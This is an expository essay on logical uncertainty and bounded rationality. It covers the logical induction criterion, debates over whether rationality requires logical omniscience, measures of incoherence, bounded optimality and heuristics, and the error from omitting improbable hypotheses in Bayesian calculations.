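A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B on its own. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, those shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

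Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. This requirement is weaker than immunity to Dutch books. The bookie who won 81 cents by looking up the billionth digit of pi has not exploited anyone in this sense, but would have with an efficient method for winning that amount again and again.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The paper proves that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion for any stream of proofs. The algorithm works out what the traders would do at each possible price, then chooses prices at which they cannot gain at its expense.

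Suppose there are only two traders and one sentence. At a price of p dollars, the first trader orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares and the second orders 30 × (0.2 − p), where a negative order is a sale. Their combined order is 12 − 40p, which is zero when p = 0.30. At that price the first trader buys three shares and the second sells three. Any gain to one trader equals the other's loss, so the algorithm has no money at risk.

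Continuity guarantees that suitable prices exist. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold whenever it was not would trade at every price. If the trader's orders instead change continuously with the price, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither. For many sentences, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, shows that suitable prices exist.

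There are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day. It also limits how much each can lose, because otherwise one trader's losses could offset another's winnings. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the supertrader could too. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that the supertrader cannot exploit them, so no efficient trader can either.

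### A trader that bets on digits of pi

A program can calculate the nth digit of pi in a time that grows only as a power of n, so an efficient trader could calculate the nth digit by day n. To get digits that are hard to predict, *Logical Induction* uses positions much further along, given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth has more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

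Let the sentence for day n be "the digit in the nth of these positions is 7". Suppose that a tenth of these sentences are true in the long run, and that no efficient strategy can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common. If the price of each new sentence stays at 15 cents, a trader can sell one share and wait for the stream of proofs to settle the bet before selling another. The trader keeps 15 cents if the digit is not 7 and loses 85 cents if it is. In ten typical bets, the trader wins nine times and loses once, for a profit of 9 × $0.15 − $0.85 = $0.50.

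A run of 7s might put the trader in debt at first. But its average profit tends to 5 cents a bet, so its total profit grows without limit and its debt never exceeds some fixed amount. The trader therefore exploits the market.

The trader has to wait between bets. If it sold a share every day, its unsettled bets would accumulate, and its possible losses would have no limit because there would always be a remaining world in which all the digits were 7s. It must also adjust its sales gradually, for instance by selling nothing at 12 cents or less, half a share at 13 cents and a whole share at 14 cents or more.

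A second trader can exploit prices that are too low. If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader buys one share at a time and makes $0.95 − 9 × $0.05 = $0.50 in ten typical bets. Similar traders can exploit any other gap from 10 cents, however small. To avoid exploitation, the price of each new sentence must approach 10 cents. This corresponds to a credence of 0.1, which most people have in the billionth digit being a 7, and the criterion gives a reason to prefer it to 0.91.

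### What the criterion guarantees

*Logical Induction* proves many other results in the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any prices that lacked the desired property. For example, it proves that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could keep buying a share at the low price and selling it at the high one forever, making at least 20 cents each time.

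The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem tends to $1, the price of every refutable sentence tends to $0, and the limiting price of "A or B" equals the sum of the limiting prices of A and B when A and B provably exclude each other. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because no program can calculate the limiting prices to a chosen accuracy. The algorithm's prices approach them, but there is no general way to tell how close the current price is.

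The reasoner's results about timing are more impressive than its coherence in the limit, which an algorithm published by Abram Demski in 2012 also has. Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem a day, and the proofs get longer so quickly that the nth theorem is proved only long after day n. The reasoner's credence in the nth theorem on day n still tends to 1 as n grows. For example, a slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although nobody can prove that it always will. The reasoner learns to be confident by day n that the nth output will be one of these numbers, long before anyone could finish running the program. Its credences in the three possible outputs also eventually add up to about 1, even if it has no idea which is correct.

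*Logical Induction* compares assigning probabilities to unproved statements with how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could judge the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust new ones he could not yet prove.

The prices are also calibrated in a limited sense. If the reasoner prices infinitely many sentences near 80 cents, and the proportion of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. A reasoner could meet this condition by pricing some obviously true sentences at 80 cents to offset its mistakes. A stronger theorem rules this out by extending the result to any subset of the sentences that an efficient method can pick out using the prices.

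The proportion does not always converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block is assigned its own unpredictable digit of pi, and all the sentences in the block are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence. But each block is much larger than all the earlier ones together, so at the end of a block most of the sentences so far have the same truth value. The reasoner then looks badly calibrated even though it has made no mistake.

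### What the theorems leave out

All of these results concern what happens eventually. If a sequence of prices satisfies the criterion, it would still do so after we changed every price on day 23, or on each of the first million days, to zero. So no list of prices for a single day can violate the criterion, however foolish the prices are. The bets on pi show how long "eventually" can be, since the trader would have to wait for someone to compute the digit in the fourth position before making a fifth bet. According to the paper, its guarantees come with poor bounds on the rate of convergence.

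The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It has to simulate more and more traders every day and find prices for all the sentences they trade. We can make it faster by restricting the traders, for example to those whose running time grows no faster than n², but it then detects fewer patterns.

The criterion also does not help with a single decision, such as whether a digit of pi is worth computing for a $10 prize. The algorithm does not, in the paper's words, "think about what to think about", and it cannot concentrate its computation on the sentence someone needs to know about.

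Even with unlimited time, the algorithm could remain uncertain of a true conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose it is true but the axioms cannot prove it. They can still prove each instance, such as 10 = 3 + 7, and the reasoner will learn to expect new instances to be true. But the price of the conjecture itself will converge to less than $1. The paper shows that the limiting price of any sentence the axioms neither prove nor refute is strictly between zero and $1. The proof that the price cannot tend to zero uses a trader that buys one share when the price drops to 50 cents, another when it drops to 25 cents, and so on. The trader never spends more than $1, but if the price tended to zero, it would accumulate an unlimited number of shares that might all pay out.

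Some philosophers think that a good reasoner who has checked every instance of a general claim should become certain of it. No computable method that becomes coherent in the limit can do this for every such claim. This is hard to count against such a method, since some worlds in which Goldbach's conjecture is false would still be compatible with all the axioms.

### Can it learn from analogies?

In the discussion below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield objected that the theory does little to explain what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture. He thinks the reason is often an analogy. He quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. Experts did not agree on whether it was true until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. The evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct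 bearing on Poincaré's, but it persuaded them that both were true.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that the algorithm does learn from some analogies. Suppose an efficient program can write down two sequences of hard sentences, about different kinds of mathematical object, whose corresponding members are usually both true or both false. A trader can profit if the prices fail to reflect this correlation, so they have to reflect it. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, doubted that many real analogies could be expressed as such neatly matched sequences. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but argued that mathematicians' creative leaps might follow a procedure that an efficient program could carry out. If so, some trader uses that procedure, and the prices must eventually be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions.

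This reply is correct, but it does not give Corfield what he wanted. It guarantees that the algorithm will eventually match any efficient method of judging conjectures, but it does not identify a good method. Nobody could use it to work out how much Thurston's work should have raised their credence in the Poincaré conjecture. Yuan thinks that how mathematicians actually use analogies is mainly a question for cognitive science, and that the paper instead addresses how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think.

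### Does the market justify classical logic?

The Dutch book argument yields the probability axioms only because it counts exactly the logically possible worlds. Demski (2025), in *Market Logic I*, makes a similar objection to logical induction. The worlds used to value a trader's shares must all obey the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not". If a share in S costs 50 cents and a share in not-S costs 45, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and be sure of getting $1. Such trades push the two prices towards a total of $1, but only because exactly one of the two sentences is true in each of these worlds. Demski concludes that the theorems provide no evidence that people ought to follow classical logic or classical probability, since the set-up assumes both.

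Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version that uses intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic, so the prices of S and not-S need not add up to $1. Conditioning on "S or not-S" recovers the classical probabilities.

Demski would rather not choose a logic in advance. His market trades goods of any kind, priced between $0 and $1, and he looks for logical relationships in the trades that can never lose money. A certificate that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow is always worth at least as much as one that pays $1 only if tomorrow is rainy and the morning is cloudy. Anyone who has the second should be willing to swap it for the first, whatever their prices, which corresponds to "rain and cloud" implying "rain". Negation corresponds to selling a good the seller does not own. The seller has to set aside $1 in case the good rises to its maximum price, and so holds a dollar minus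 the good. This resembles negation in a logic developed by Jan Łukasiewicz, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

The objection is right about how the paper defines exploitation. It matters most to people who are unsure about classical logic, like those Williams had in mind, because the criterion gives them no reason to change their minds. A mathematician who already accepts classical logic can still use the results on timely learning and calibration. *Market Logic I* only sketches an alternative. It does not define a computable version of its market or prove counterparts to those results.

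## What an ideal standard says about bounded agents

No program can meet the standard that the probability axioms set for credences in arithmetic, and no usable program can meet the standard set by logical induction. What these standards imply about people depends on how we interpret them. They might be norms that bind everyone, so that a student who is unsure of Peirce's law is to that extent irrational. They might be targets that nobody reaches but everyone should approach as closely as they can. Or logical omniscience might be an assumption that only makes the calculation easier, like the frictionless plane in physics, and not a goal for people at all.

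### Omniscience as a norm

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, holds that the axioms correctly describe how we ought to reason. His asymmetry thesis is that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical matters. Richard Foley had objected in 1993 that we have no good reason to treat the two differently. He argued that if logical omniscience is an ideal because we can approximate it more or less closely, then so is knowing every fact, and nobody thinks people are irrational for falling short of that.

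Smithies answers by comparing two cases. If a demon makes someone see trees where there are none, her beliefs about trees are false, but she may still be perfectly rational. If the demon instead makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality.

The other comparison comes from David Christensen. Kelly knows that there is a grizzly cub close to her and that being close to one is dangerous, but she fails to connect these facts. Cherry also knows that being close to a cub is dangerous, but has no idea that there is one near Kelly. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that removing every mistake like Kelly's would lead to logical omniscience, though it would never give anyone knowledge of all the facts.

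The example is convincing about Kelly, but her inference takes only one step and might save her life. Pettigrew can criticise her too, because the benefit of making the inference far outweighed the effort, and he need not criticise someone who misses a theorem with a thousand-step proof. Kelly's case supports treating logic differently from facts, but it does not show that rationality requires logical omniscience.

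Smithies closes this gap with a theory of justification. On his view, experience justifies our beliefs about the world, and because experience can mislead us, a rational person can be wrong about it. Logical truths justify belief in themselves, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Someone who guesses a theorem therefore has as much justification for believing it as someone who has proved it. But the guesser's belief is still unreasonable, because guessing could just as easily have led to a false sentence.

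This norm demands more than any human can do. Smithies replies that people with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse, may be unable to stop believing it but are still irrational. He distinguishes a thin sense of "ought", which states what the ideal is, from a thick sense, which covers what we can fairly blame people for. In another of Christensen's examples, someone has checked the proof of a complex theorem several times but would not bet his house against a nickel that it is correct. According to Smithies, he ought in the thin sense to accept the bet and in the thick sense to refuse it. These two verdicts are consistent, but the thin "ought" is useless as advice to anyone who might have made a mistake.

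### One ranking, different limits

Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, connects the two standards through the ordinary meaning of "ought". Kerry ought to return her library books by 6 p.m. But it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, so she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both rank her options by the library's rules, but the second does so given that the books will be late.

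Carr thinks that ideal and ordinary standards rank states of belief in the same way, and differ only in which human limits they hold fixed. For example, a person ought never to forget any evidence, but if she has forgotten some, she ought to have credences that fit what she remembers.

Carr argues that the top of the ranking is worth studying, even though it is unreachable, because only the top is "normatively robust", meaning that it does not depend on convention or context. Her main example is Fictional Lagrange, who infers from the axioms of arithmetic, with no steps in between, that every natural number is the sum of four squares (7, for instance, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). The rule he follows never leads from truth to falsehood, yet by ordinary standards his belief seems irrational.

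To explain this, Carr draws on Dogramaci's earlier view that we call beliefs rational or irrational partly to encourage people to reason in ways that make their testimony trustworthy. Nobody can learn or check infinitely many valid rules, so a community has to settle on a few. Ours don't include Lagrange's rule, though a different few might have served just as well.

The choice of which limits to excuse looks equally conventional to Carr. We excuse limited memory and computing power, but not bias or overrating one's own driving. We cannot justify this distinction by saying that everyone has a limited memory, since many biases are just as universal. Nor can we say that only biases can be improved, because people can also train their memories.

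This shows that no set of limits is right for every purpose, but many purposes determine which limits apply. A hospital choosing a diagnostic routine knows how long its doctors have with each patient and which tests they can order. Given those facts, one routine can be better than another whatever conventions people have about rationality. Carr would say that this verdict is not robust in her sense because it depends on context. It is still objective, and the hospital needs it to choose a routine.

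### Omniscience as a convenience

Smithies and Carr think that ideal norms are genuine norms. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that many so-called norms of rationality are only simplifications made for convenience. He compares them to the assumptions that fluids are incompressible and that we can ignore the gravity of distant bodies.

In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) explains how a model can contain false assumptions and still support conclusions about what people ought to believe. Suppose we accept the norm that nobody should have less credence in a claim than in something they know entails it. Keeping track of which entailments a person knows is complicated, so we assume they know all of them. The norm and this simplification make the modelled person logically omniscient, but only the norm concerns how real people ought to be.

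Users of a model therefore need what Roussos calls a key, like the key of a map, to know which of the model's features to apply to the world. Here, the key would include a warning against using the model to study how people make deductions. Scientists also use different models of the same thing for different purposes. They treat water as a continuous fluid to study waves, and as a collection of particles to study how a drop of ink spreads.

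Roussos argues that if the axioms are a literal theory of rationality, all their consequences must be true, including that mathematicians were irrational to be unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it, but if the axioms are a model, we can ignore that consequence. This argument will not persuade Smithies, who accepts the consequence in his thin sense of "ought", but it should persuade anyone who uses the axioms every day and finds the consequence absurd.

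Roussos acknowledges that if we treat the axioms as a model, a conclusion we want to keep might depend on the simplification. He illustrates this with voting. When there are three options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. William Gehrlein showed in 1983 that such cycles become more likely as the number of voters grows, with the chance rising from about 5.6% for three voters to nearly 8.8% for a very large electorate. But the calculation assumes that voters are equally likely to have any ranking of the options. Christian List proved that with suitable departures from this assumption, however slight, the chance of a cycle instead shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, and observed cycles are in fact rare.

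We can test the probability axioms in a similar way. In Hacking's and Pettigrew's models, which let people consider impossible worlds, additivity still holds for claims that a person knows to be incompatible, but a beginner need not be certain of Peirce's law. This is good evidence that additivity for such claims is a real norm, and that the demand for omniscience is a product of the simplification.

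Daoust (2026) asks for this kind of test in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, a reply to Carr. He argues that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other contexts. He adds that capturing the fundamental nature of these norms requires the frameworks of non-ideal epistemology, whereas Carr thinks that only ideal epistemology can capture it. Daoust and Carr are partly talking about different things. A norm could be independent of convention, as Carr requires, and still fail once the agent's memory is limited. For anyone who wants to apply the norm to people, that failure matters more than whether the norm is independent of convention.

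### The benefits of being less incoherent

Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argued that an unattainable ideal is relevant to us as long as we can make sense of better and worse approximations to it. He extended the probabilistic theory of belief to incoherent credences and showed how to rank them by how coherent they are.

In her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel asks what people gain by moving up such a ranking. Jackson explains her distinction between two kinds of good in *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of the book. Some goods, like a dream job, give nothing to a person who only comes close, while others, like learning a language, bring benefits with every improvement, even without fluency. Staffel argues that coherence is of the second kind. More coherent credences guide action better because they expose a person to smaller losses from Dutch books,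 and some ways of becoming more coherent are certain to improve accuracy.

The table shows both benefits for someone who starts with credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. The sure loss is what they lose if, for each claim, they pay a price in dollars equal to their credence for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. The last two columns give the total squared penalty for the two credences.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Sure loss | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
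|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | $0.20 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | $0.10 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | none | 0.320 | 0.720 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | none | 0.020 | 1.620 |

Moving from 0.60 to 0.55 in each claim halves the sure loss and lowers the penalty whether or not A is true, so the person benefits before becoming fully coherent. Moving to 0.5 in each removes the sure loss and lowers the penalty a little further. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are also coherent, but if A is false their penalty is 1.62, more than three times the original penalty.

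The distance measure matters as well, because moving to the nearest coherent credences can reduce accuracy if we measure nearness in the wrong way. Staffel discusses four measures, including the total change in the credences (absolute distance) and straight-line distance (Euclidean distance). By straight-line distance, 0.5 and 0.5 are the nearest coherent credences to 0.6 and 0.6. By total change, 0.6 and 0.4 are just as near, because both moves change the credences by 0.2 altogether. But moving to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the penalty from 0.52 to 0.72 if A is false.

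The guaranteed improvement in accuracy is also small, at most 0.02 here. A person with good evidence for A may do much better to choose 0.6 and 0.4, or even 0.9 and 0.1, and accept the risk. Staffel's argument shows that incoherent credences are less accurate than they could be, but people still have to look at their evidence to decide which credences to change.

Jackson was disappointed that Staffel offers her theory only as a way to evaluate thinkers, not as advice to them. In this example, the advice is easy to give. But with many logically connected claims, computing whether a set of credences is coherent is too hard for most bounded thinkers, and finding the nearest coherent set is even harder.

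### When getting closer is not an improvement

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability and Guidance Value*, Jason Konek accepts Staffel's measures of accuracy but not her measure of practical value. He thinks exposure to Dutch books is the wrong way to measure how well credences guide action, and he proposes a different measure. He sees this as a small correction to Staffel's argument.

A simple calculation shows why the correction need not be large. Suppose that, instead of meeting a bookie, the person is offered a $1 bet on A at a random price between zero and $1, and buys it if the price is below their credence p. Compared with someone who knows whether A is true, they lose an average of (1 − p)²/2 dollars if it is true, from refusing good bets, and p²/2 if it is false, from accepting bad ones. These losses are half the squared penalties. If they are also offered a bet on not-A in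 the same way, lowering both credences from 0.6 to 0.5 cuts their combined average loss from 26 cents to 25 cents, whether or not A is true. Coherence still helps, but by much less than the 20 cents a bookie could take.

In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), Boris Babic objects that when incoherent people update by Bayesian methods, they can become more or less coherent depending on what they happen to observe. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in H and 0.3 in not-H, perhaps because they met the two claims in different wording. They take a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and apply Bayes' theorem to each claim separately. If the test favours H, their credences become about 0.97 and 0.10, which add up to 1.07. If it favours not-H, they become about 0.69 and 0.63, which add up to 1.32. The person reasons the same way in both cases, so it seems wrong to call them more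 rational in one than the other.

A defender of Staffel could recommend correcting the credences before taking the test. If the person moves to 0.8 and 0.2, they will stay coherent whatever the result. But this reply works only for people who notice the incoherence. For everyone else, Babic is right that a person's degree of incoherence at a given moment is a poor guide to how well they reason.

Smithies gives a simpler example against measuring rationality by closeness to the ideal. Suppose someone receives a list of 50 theorems and 50 sentences that contradict theorems, all so complicated that they can only guess which is which. The ideal credences are 1 in each theorem and 0 in each of the other sentences. The reasonable response is to have credence 0.5 in every sentence, but someone who guessed and got lucky could be much closer to the ideal.

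A defender might answer that guessing usually takes people further from the ideal. Someone who assigns 0.9 or 0.1 to each sentence at random has an expected squared distance from the ideal of 41 for the whole list, compared with 25 for someone who assigns 0.5 throughout. But this answer evaluates the method instead of the resulting credences. Smithies recommends evaluating the method, and on his account credences are closer to ideally rational if they result from better reasoning.

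Christensen's best-known case is harder for everyone. A logician has coffee with a friend, then proves a theorem T and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague tells her that the friend has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors in reasoning, and they notice nothing except sweaty palms. Her palms are sweaty. Suppose she thinks her proofs are right half the time when the drug affects her and 99% of the time when it doesn't. Her credence in T should then be about 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.50.

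If T is a logical truth, the probability axioms require a credence of 1 in it. An agent who raised her credence from 0.5 to 0.8 would be closer to 1, but she would have to disregard a warning she has every reason to trust. Christensen concludes that rationality does not require logical omniscience, because a rational person respects evidence of their own mistakes.

Smithies replies that the warning leaves the logician's justification for T intact but prevents her from using it well. If she argued that T is certain and that she therefore made no mistake, she could easily have reached the same conclusion about a flawed proof. An ideal agent could use that argument because a flawed proof would never have convinced it. This reply defends the norm for ideal agents but gives up on judging the logician by how close she comes to it, since her best credence is halfway between certainty that T is true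 and certainty that it is false.

Personal Probabilism handles the list of 100 sentences easily, since nobody has ruled out any of the relevant worlds. It has more trouble with the coffee case. If checking the proof ruled out every world where T is false, the agent has to bring some of those worlds back after the warning, but Pettigrew's rule for learning only removes worlds.

Daoust raised a related difficulty in an earlier paper, *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*. To measure how far a person is from the ideal, we have to imagine an ideal thinker with the same evidence, and sometimes no such thinker is possible. Suppose a bookkeeper learns that she got three of her last ten sums wrong. An ideal counterpart would have made no mistakes, so it could not know this about itself. The bookkeeper should have a credence of roughly 0.7 in her next answer, and we cannot work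 that out by asking what her counterpart would think.

Approximating the ideal is therefore a good policy when a person already understands how claims are related, as with A and not-A, but a bad one for claims about logic that the person has no reliable way of checking.

### Starting from the limits

Some researchers begin with the agent's limits and ask what it is best to do within them. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian took this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A program is bounded optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the environments it will face. In symbols, the best program is

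l* = argmax V(l, M, E, U), over all programs l that run on M,

where M is the machine, E the class of environments, U the utility function and V the expected utility of running l.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail, with a letter arriving every second. A small network reads an address in half a second and is right 90% of the time. A large one takes two seconds and is right 99% of the time, so it can read only half the letters and sorts 49.5% of all letters correctly. The small network is better on this machine, but the large one is better on a machine that runs twice as fast, because it can then read every letter.

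The definition avoids the regress of deciding whether to think about thinking, because the program need not calculate that it is optimal. It only has to be better than the alternatives, and a designer can compare them in advance. But finding the best program is usually even harder than solving the original problem, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

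Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar ideas to human psychology in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They look for the mental strategy that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation,

among the strategies the brain can carry out. Psychologists can then test whether people use it, and revise their assumptions about the brain's limits if they do not.

In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues discuss a calculation that shows how a crude strategy can be best. Suppose a person must choose between two answers and can imagine possible outcomes one at a time. The chance that an imagined outcome favours an answer equals the chance that the answer is correct, and across questions this chance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person who imagines one outcome and goes with it is right 2/3 of the time. Going with the majority of three raises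 this to 70%, and even unlimited imagining would raise it only to 75%. If a right answer earns $1 and imagining each outcome takes effort worth two cents, the expected net gain is about 64.7 cents with one outcome and 64 cents with three. The person should therefore stop after one, although this makes their answers look erratic.

In their work on fast and frugal heuristics, Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues compare simple rules by how accurately they predict new cases and how little information they need, rather than trying to maximise a single quantity. They also ask which environments suit each rule. Their best-known rule, take-the-best, decides which of two items scores higher, such as which of two German cities has more people. It checks cues in order of reliability, starting perhaps with whether either city is the national capital, and uses the first cue that distinguishes the two cities.

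Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule in 1999 on 20 real data sets, on subjects from city populations to school drop-out rates. They compared it with tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each item, and with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates a weight for every cue. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

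| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the original data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the original data best but predicted the new data worst, because with so few cases, some of its estimated weights reflected chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best ignores most of the information, so it picks up fewer of these patterns.

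This is strong evidence that using more information and calculation can make predictions worse, but weaker evidence against the Bayesian ideal, because regression is not that ideal. A Bayesian with sensible prior credences about the weights would also discount chance patterns in the sample. But someone who cannot do the Bayesian calculation has to choose among the methods they can use, and the one that looks most like the ideal may not be the best.

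### Can accuracy require less coherence?

David Thorstad, in *The Accuracy-Coherence Tradeoff in Cognition*, argues that bounded agents often have to choose between accuracy and coherence. Agents can stay coherent more easily if they think in simple ways or use one method for every question, but more complex thinking and a variety of methods often give more accurate answers.

Suppose someone wants the chance of rain on Saturday, on Sunday, and on at least one of the two days. They could use a detailed forecast for Saturday, the barometer for Sunday, and their memory of past weekends for the chance of rain on at least one day. Or they could use a long-run average of 0.4 for each day and treat the days as independent. The top row of the table gives the best estimates a meteorologist could make with all the data, and the last column gives the sum of the squared differences from those estimates.

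| Method | Saturday | Sunday | At least one day | Total squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteorologist | 0.700 | 0.20 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Long-run average | 0.400 | 0.40 | 0.640 | 0.142 |
| Three separate methods | 0.700 | 0.25 | 0.650 | 0.013 |
| Three separate methods, repaired | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.009 |

The three separate methods give incoherent credences, since rain on at least one day cannot be less likely than rain on Saturday. These credences are still far more accurate than the coherent ones based on the long-run average. If these are the only two options, the person should choose the incoherent credences.

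The obvious reply is that, by the accuracy-dominance theorem, for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones with a lower penalty whatever the weather. Here the person can find them by moving the credences for Saturday and for the whole weekend to 0.675, halfway between 0.70 and 0.65. So credences are never accurate because they are incoherent.

The reply is correct about finished credences, but it does not refute Thorstad's claim, which is about how people should organise their thinking. The theorem does not account for the effort of finding the better credences. As with computing a digit of pi, a person should make the repair only if the improvement is worth the effort. With three claims about a weekend, the repair takes a few seconds. Someone with thousands of connected credences has no comparably quick method, and will often gain more accuracy by looking for a better forecast for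 Saturday.

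## When an improbable hypothesis can be left out of a calculation

The quickest way to save effort is to consider fewer hypotheses. A doctor who hears a cough does not calculate how probable it would be given each disease in the textbook, and philosophers who apply Bayes' theorem to an episode in the history of science usually compare only a handful of theories. They often assume that if the priors of the known theories (the credences in them before the evidence arrives) add up to nearly 1, they can ignore every other theory and still calculate the posteriors (the credences afterwards) accurately. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason 2008) shows that this assumption is false.

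Let T be a theory and E the evidence. Fitelson and Thomason prove that leaving out rivals of T whose priors add up to less than a fraction δ of P(not-T) changes the calculated value of P(E | not-T) by less than δ. To calculate P(E | not-T), we multiply each rival's prior by its likelihood, the probability it gives to E, then add up the products and divide by P(not-T). No likelihood exceeds 1, so the omitted products add up to no more than the omitted priors, which total less than δ × P(not-T). Dividing by P(not-T) leaves an error of less than δ.

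The theorem limits only the absolute error. If P(E | not-T) is about one in a billion, an error of one in a million can make our estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand. This matters because Bayes' theorem depends on ratios of probabilities.

### The exact error

The omitted hypotheses are the residual. Let K be the joint probability of the evidence and the retained hypotheses, which is the sum of each one's prior times its likelihood. Let r be the same sum for the residual. For any retained theory T,

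posterior with the residual left out = P(T and E) / K

true posterior = P(T and E) / (K + r)

and therefore

true posterior = truncated posterior × K / (K + r).

The residual can safely be left out when r is small relative to K. A small prior for the residual does not ensure this, because K may be even smaller. Including the residual would multiply every retained theory's posterior by the same factor, K / (K + r), so leaving it out keeps their odds against one another exactly right, however large r is. But it also gives the retained theories credence that belongs to the residual, whose true posterior is r / (K + r).

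*Regional summaries of Bayesian model uncertainty* (2026) proves that that fraction also equals the total variation distance between the truncated and true posteriors, which is the largest error in the probability of any set of hypotheses. If each hypothesis makes the same predictions in both calculations, the error in the probability of a future event is also no larger than this fraction.

Statisticians leave out improbable hypotheses to shorten their calculations. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (2025) deals with networks of arrows that represent how variables depend on one another. There are far too many possible networks to list, so the paper shows how to discard some of the possible sets of arrows into each variable while keeping the total variation error for whole networks below a chosen limit. This is safe because the method limits the posterior probability lost. Limiting only the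 prior probability lost would not be enough.

We often don't know the likelihoods of omitted hypotheses, but their contribution to the probability of the evidence, r, cannot exceed their total prior. If that prior is one in a million and the remaining hypotheses contribute K = 0.2, the true posteriors are within about five parts in a million of the truncated ones, whatever the omitted likelihoods are. If K is one in a billion, r could be up to a thousand times larger than K, so the truncated posteriors could be far from the true ones.

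### A ball that should not be there

In Fitelson and Thomason's main example, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, then fills an urn with 10¹⁵ balls. Theory A is true if the first head comes on the first toss, Theory B if it comes on the second, and so on to Theory Z for the 26th. (After 26 tails, they start again.) Under each of Theories A to Y, one ball is labelled "Z" and all the others are labelled with that theory's letter. Under Theory Z, every ball is labelled "Z".

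The priors are about 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for Z. Theories X, Y and Z together have a prior of about one in ten million, so leaving them out looks harmless. The table shows the probability of Theory A after each of two possible draws.

| Ball drawn | K | r | Theory A, truncated | Theory A, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Z" | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

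After an "A" ball, the omission makes no difference, since none of the omitted theories allows such a ball. After a "Z" ball, K / (K + r) is about 6.7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the truncated calculation's posterior of 0.5 by this gives Theory A's true posterior, about 3 in 100 million. The truncated calculation therefore leaves the probability of Theory A unchanged when the ball has almost refuted it.

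Fitelson and Thomason print the true value as 3 × 10⁻⁷, which appears to be a slip. Their priors and likelihoods give 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, which also fits their remark that the truncated value is off by about seven orders of magnitude. Their theorem still holds here. Leaving out X, Y and Z changes the probability of a "Z" ball given not-A by only 3 × 10⁻⁸, but makes it about 30 million times too small.

A high prior for the favoured theory does not make it safe to leave out an improbable rival. In their other example, the theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing has a prior of 0.999999, and the theory that it is a tetrahedron has one of 10⁻⁷. Every photograph from space then shows four corners joined by straight edges. They calculate that credence in the sphere should fall to about one in a thousand, but stays at 0.99999 if the calculation omits the tetrahedron.

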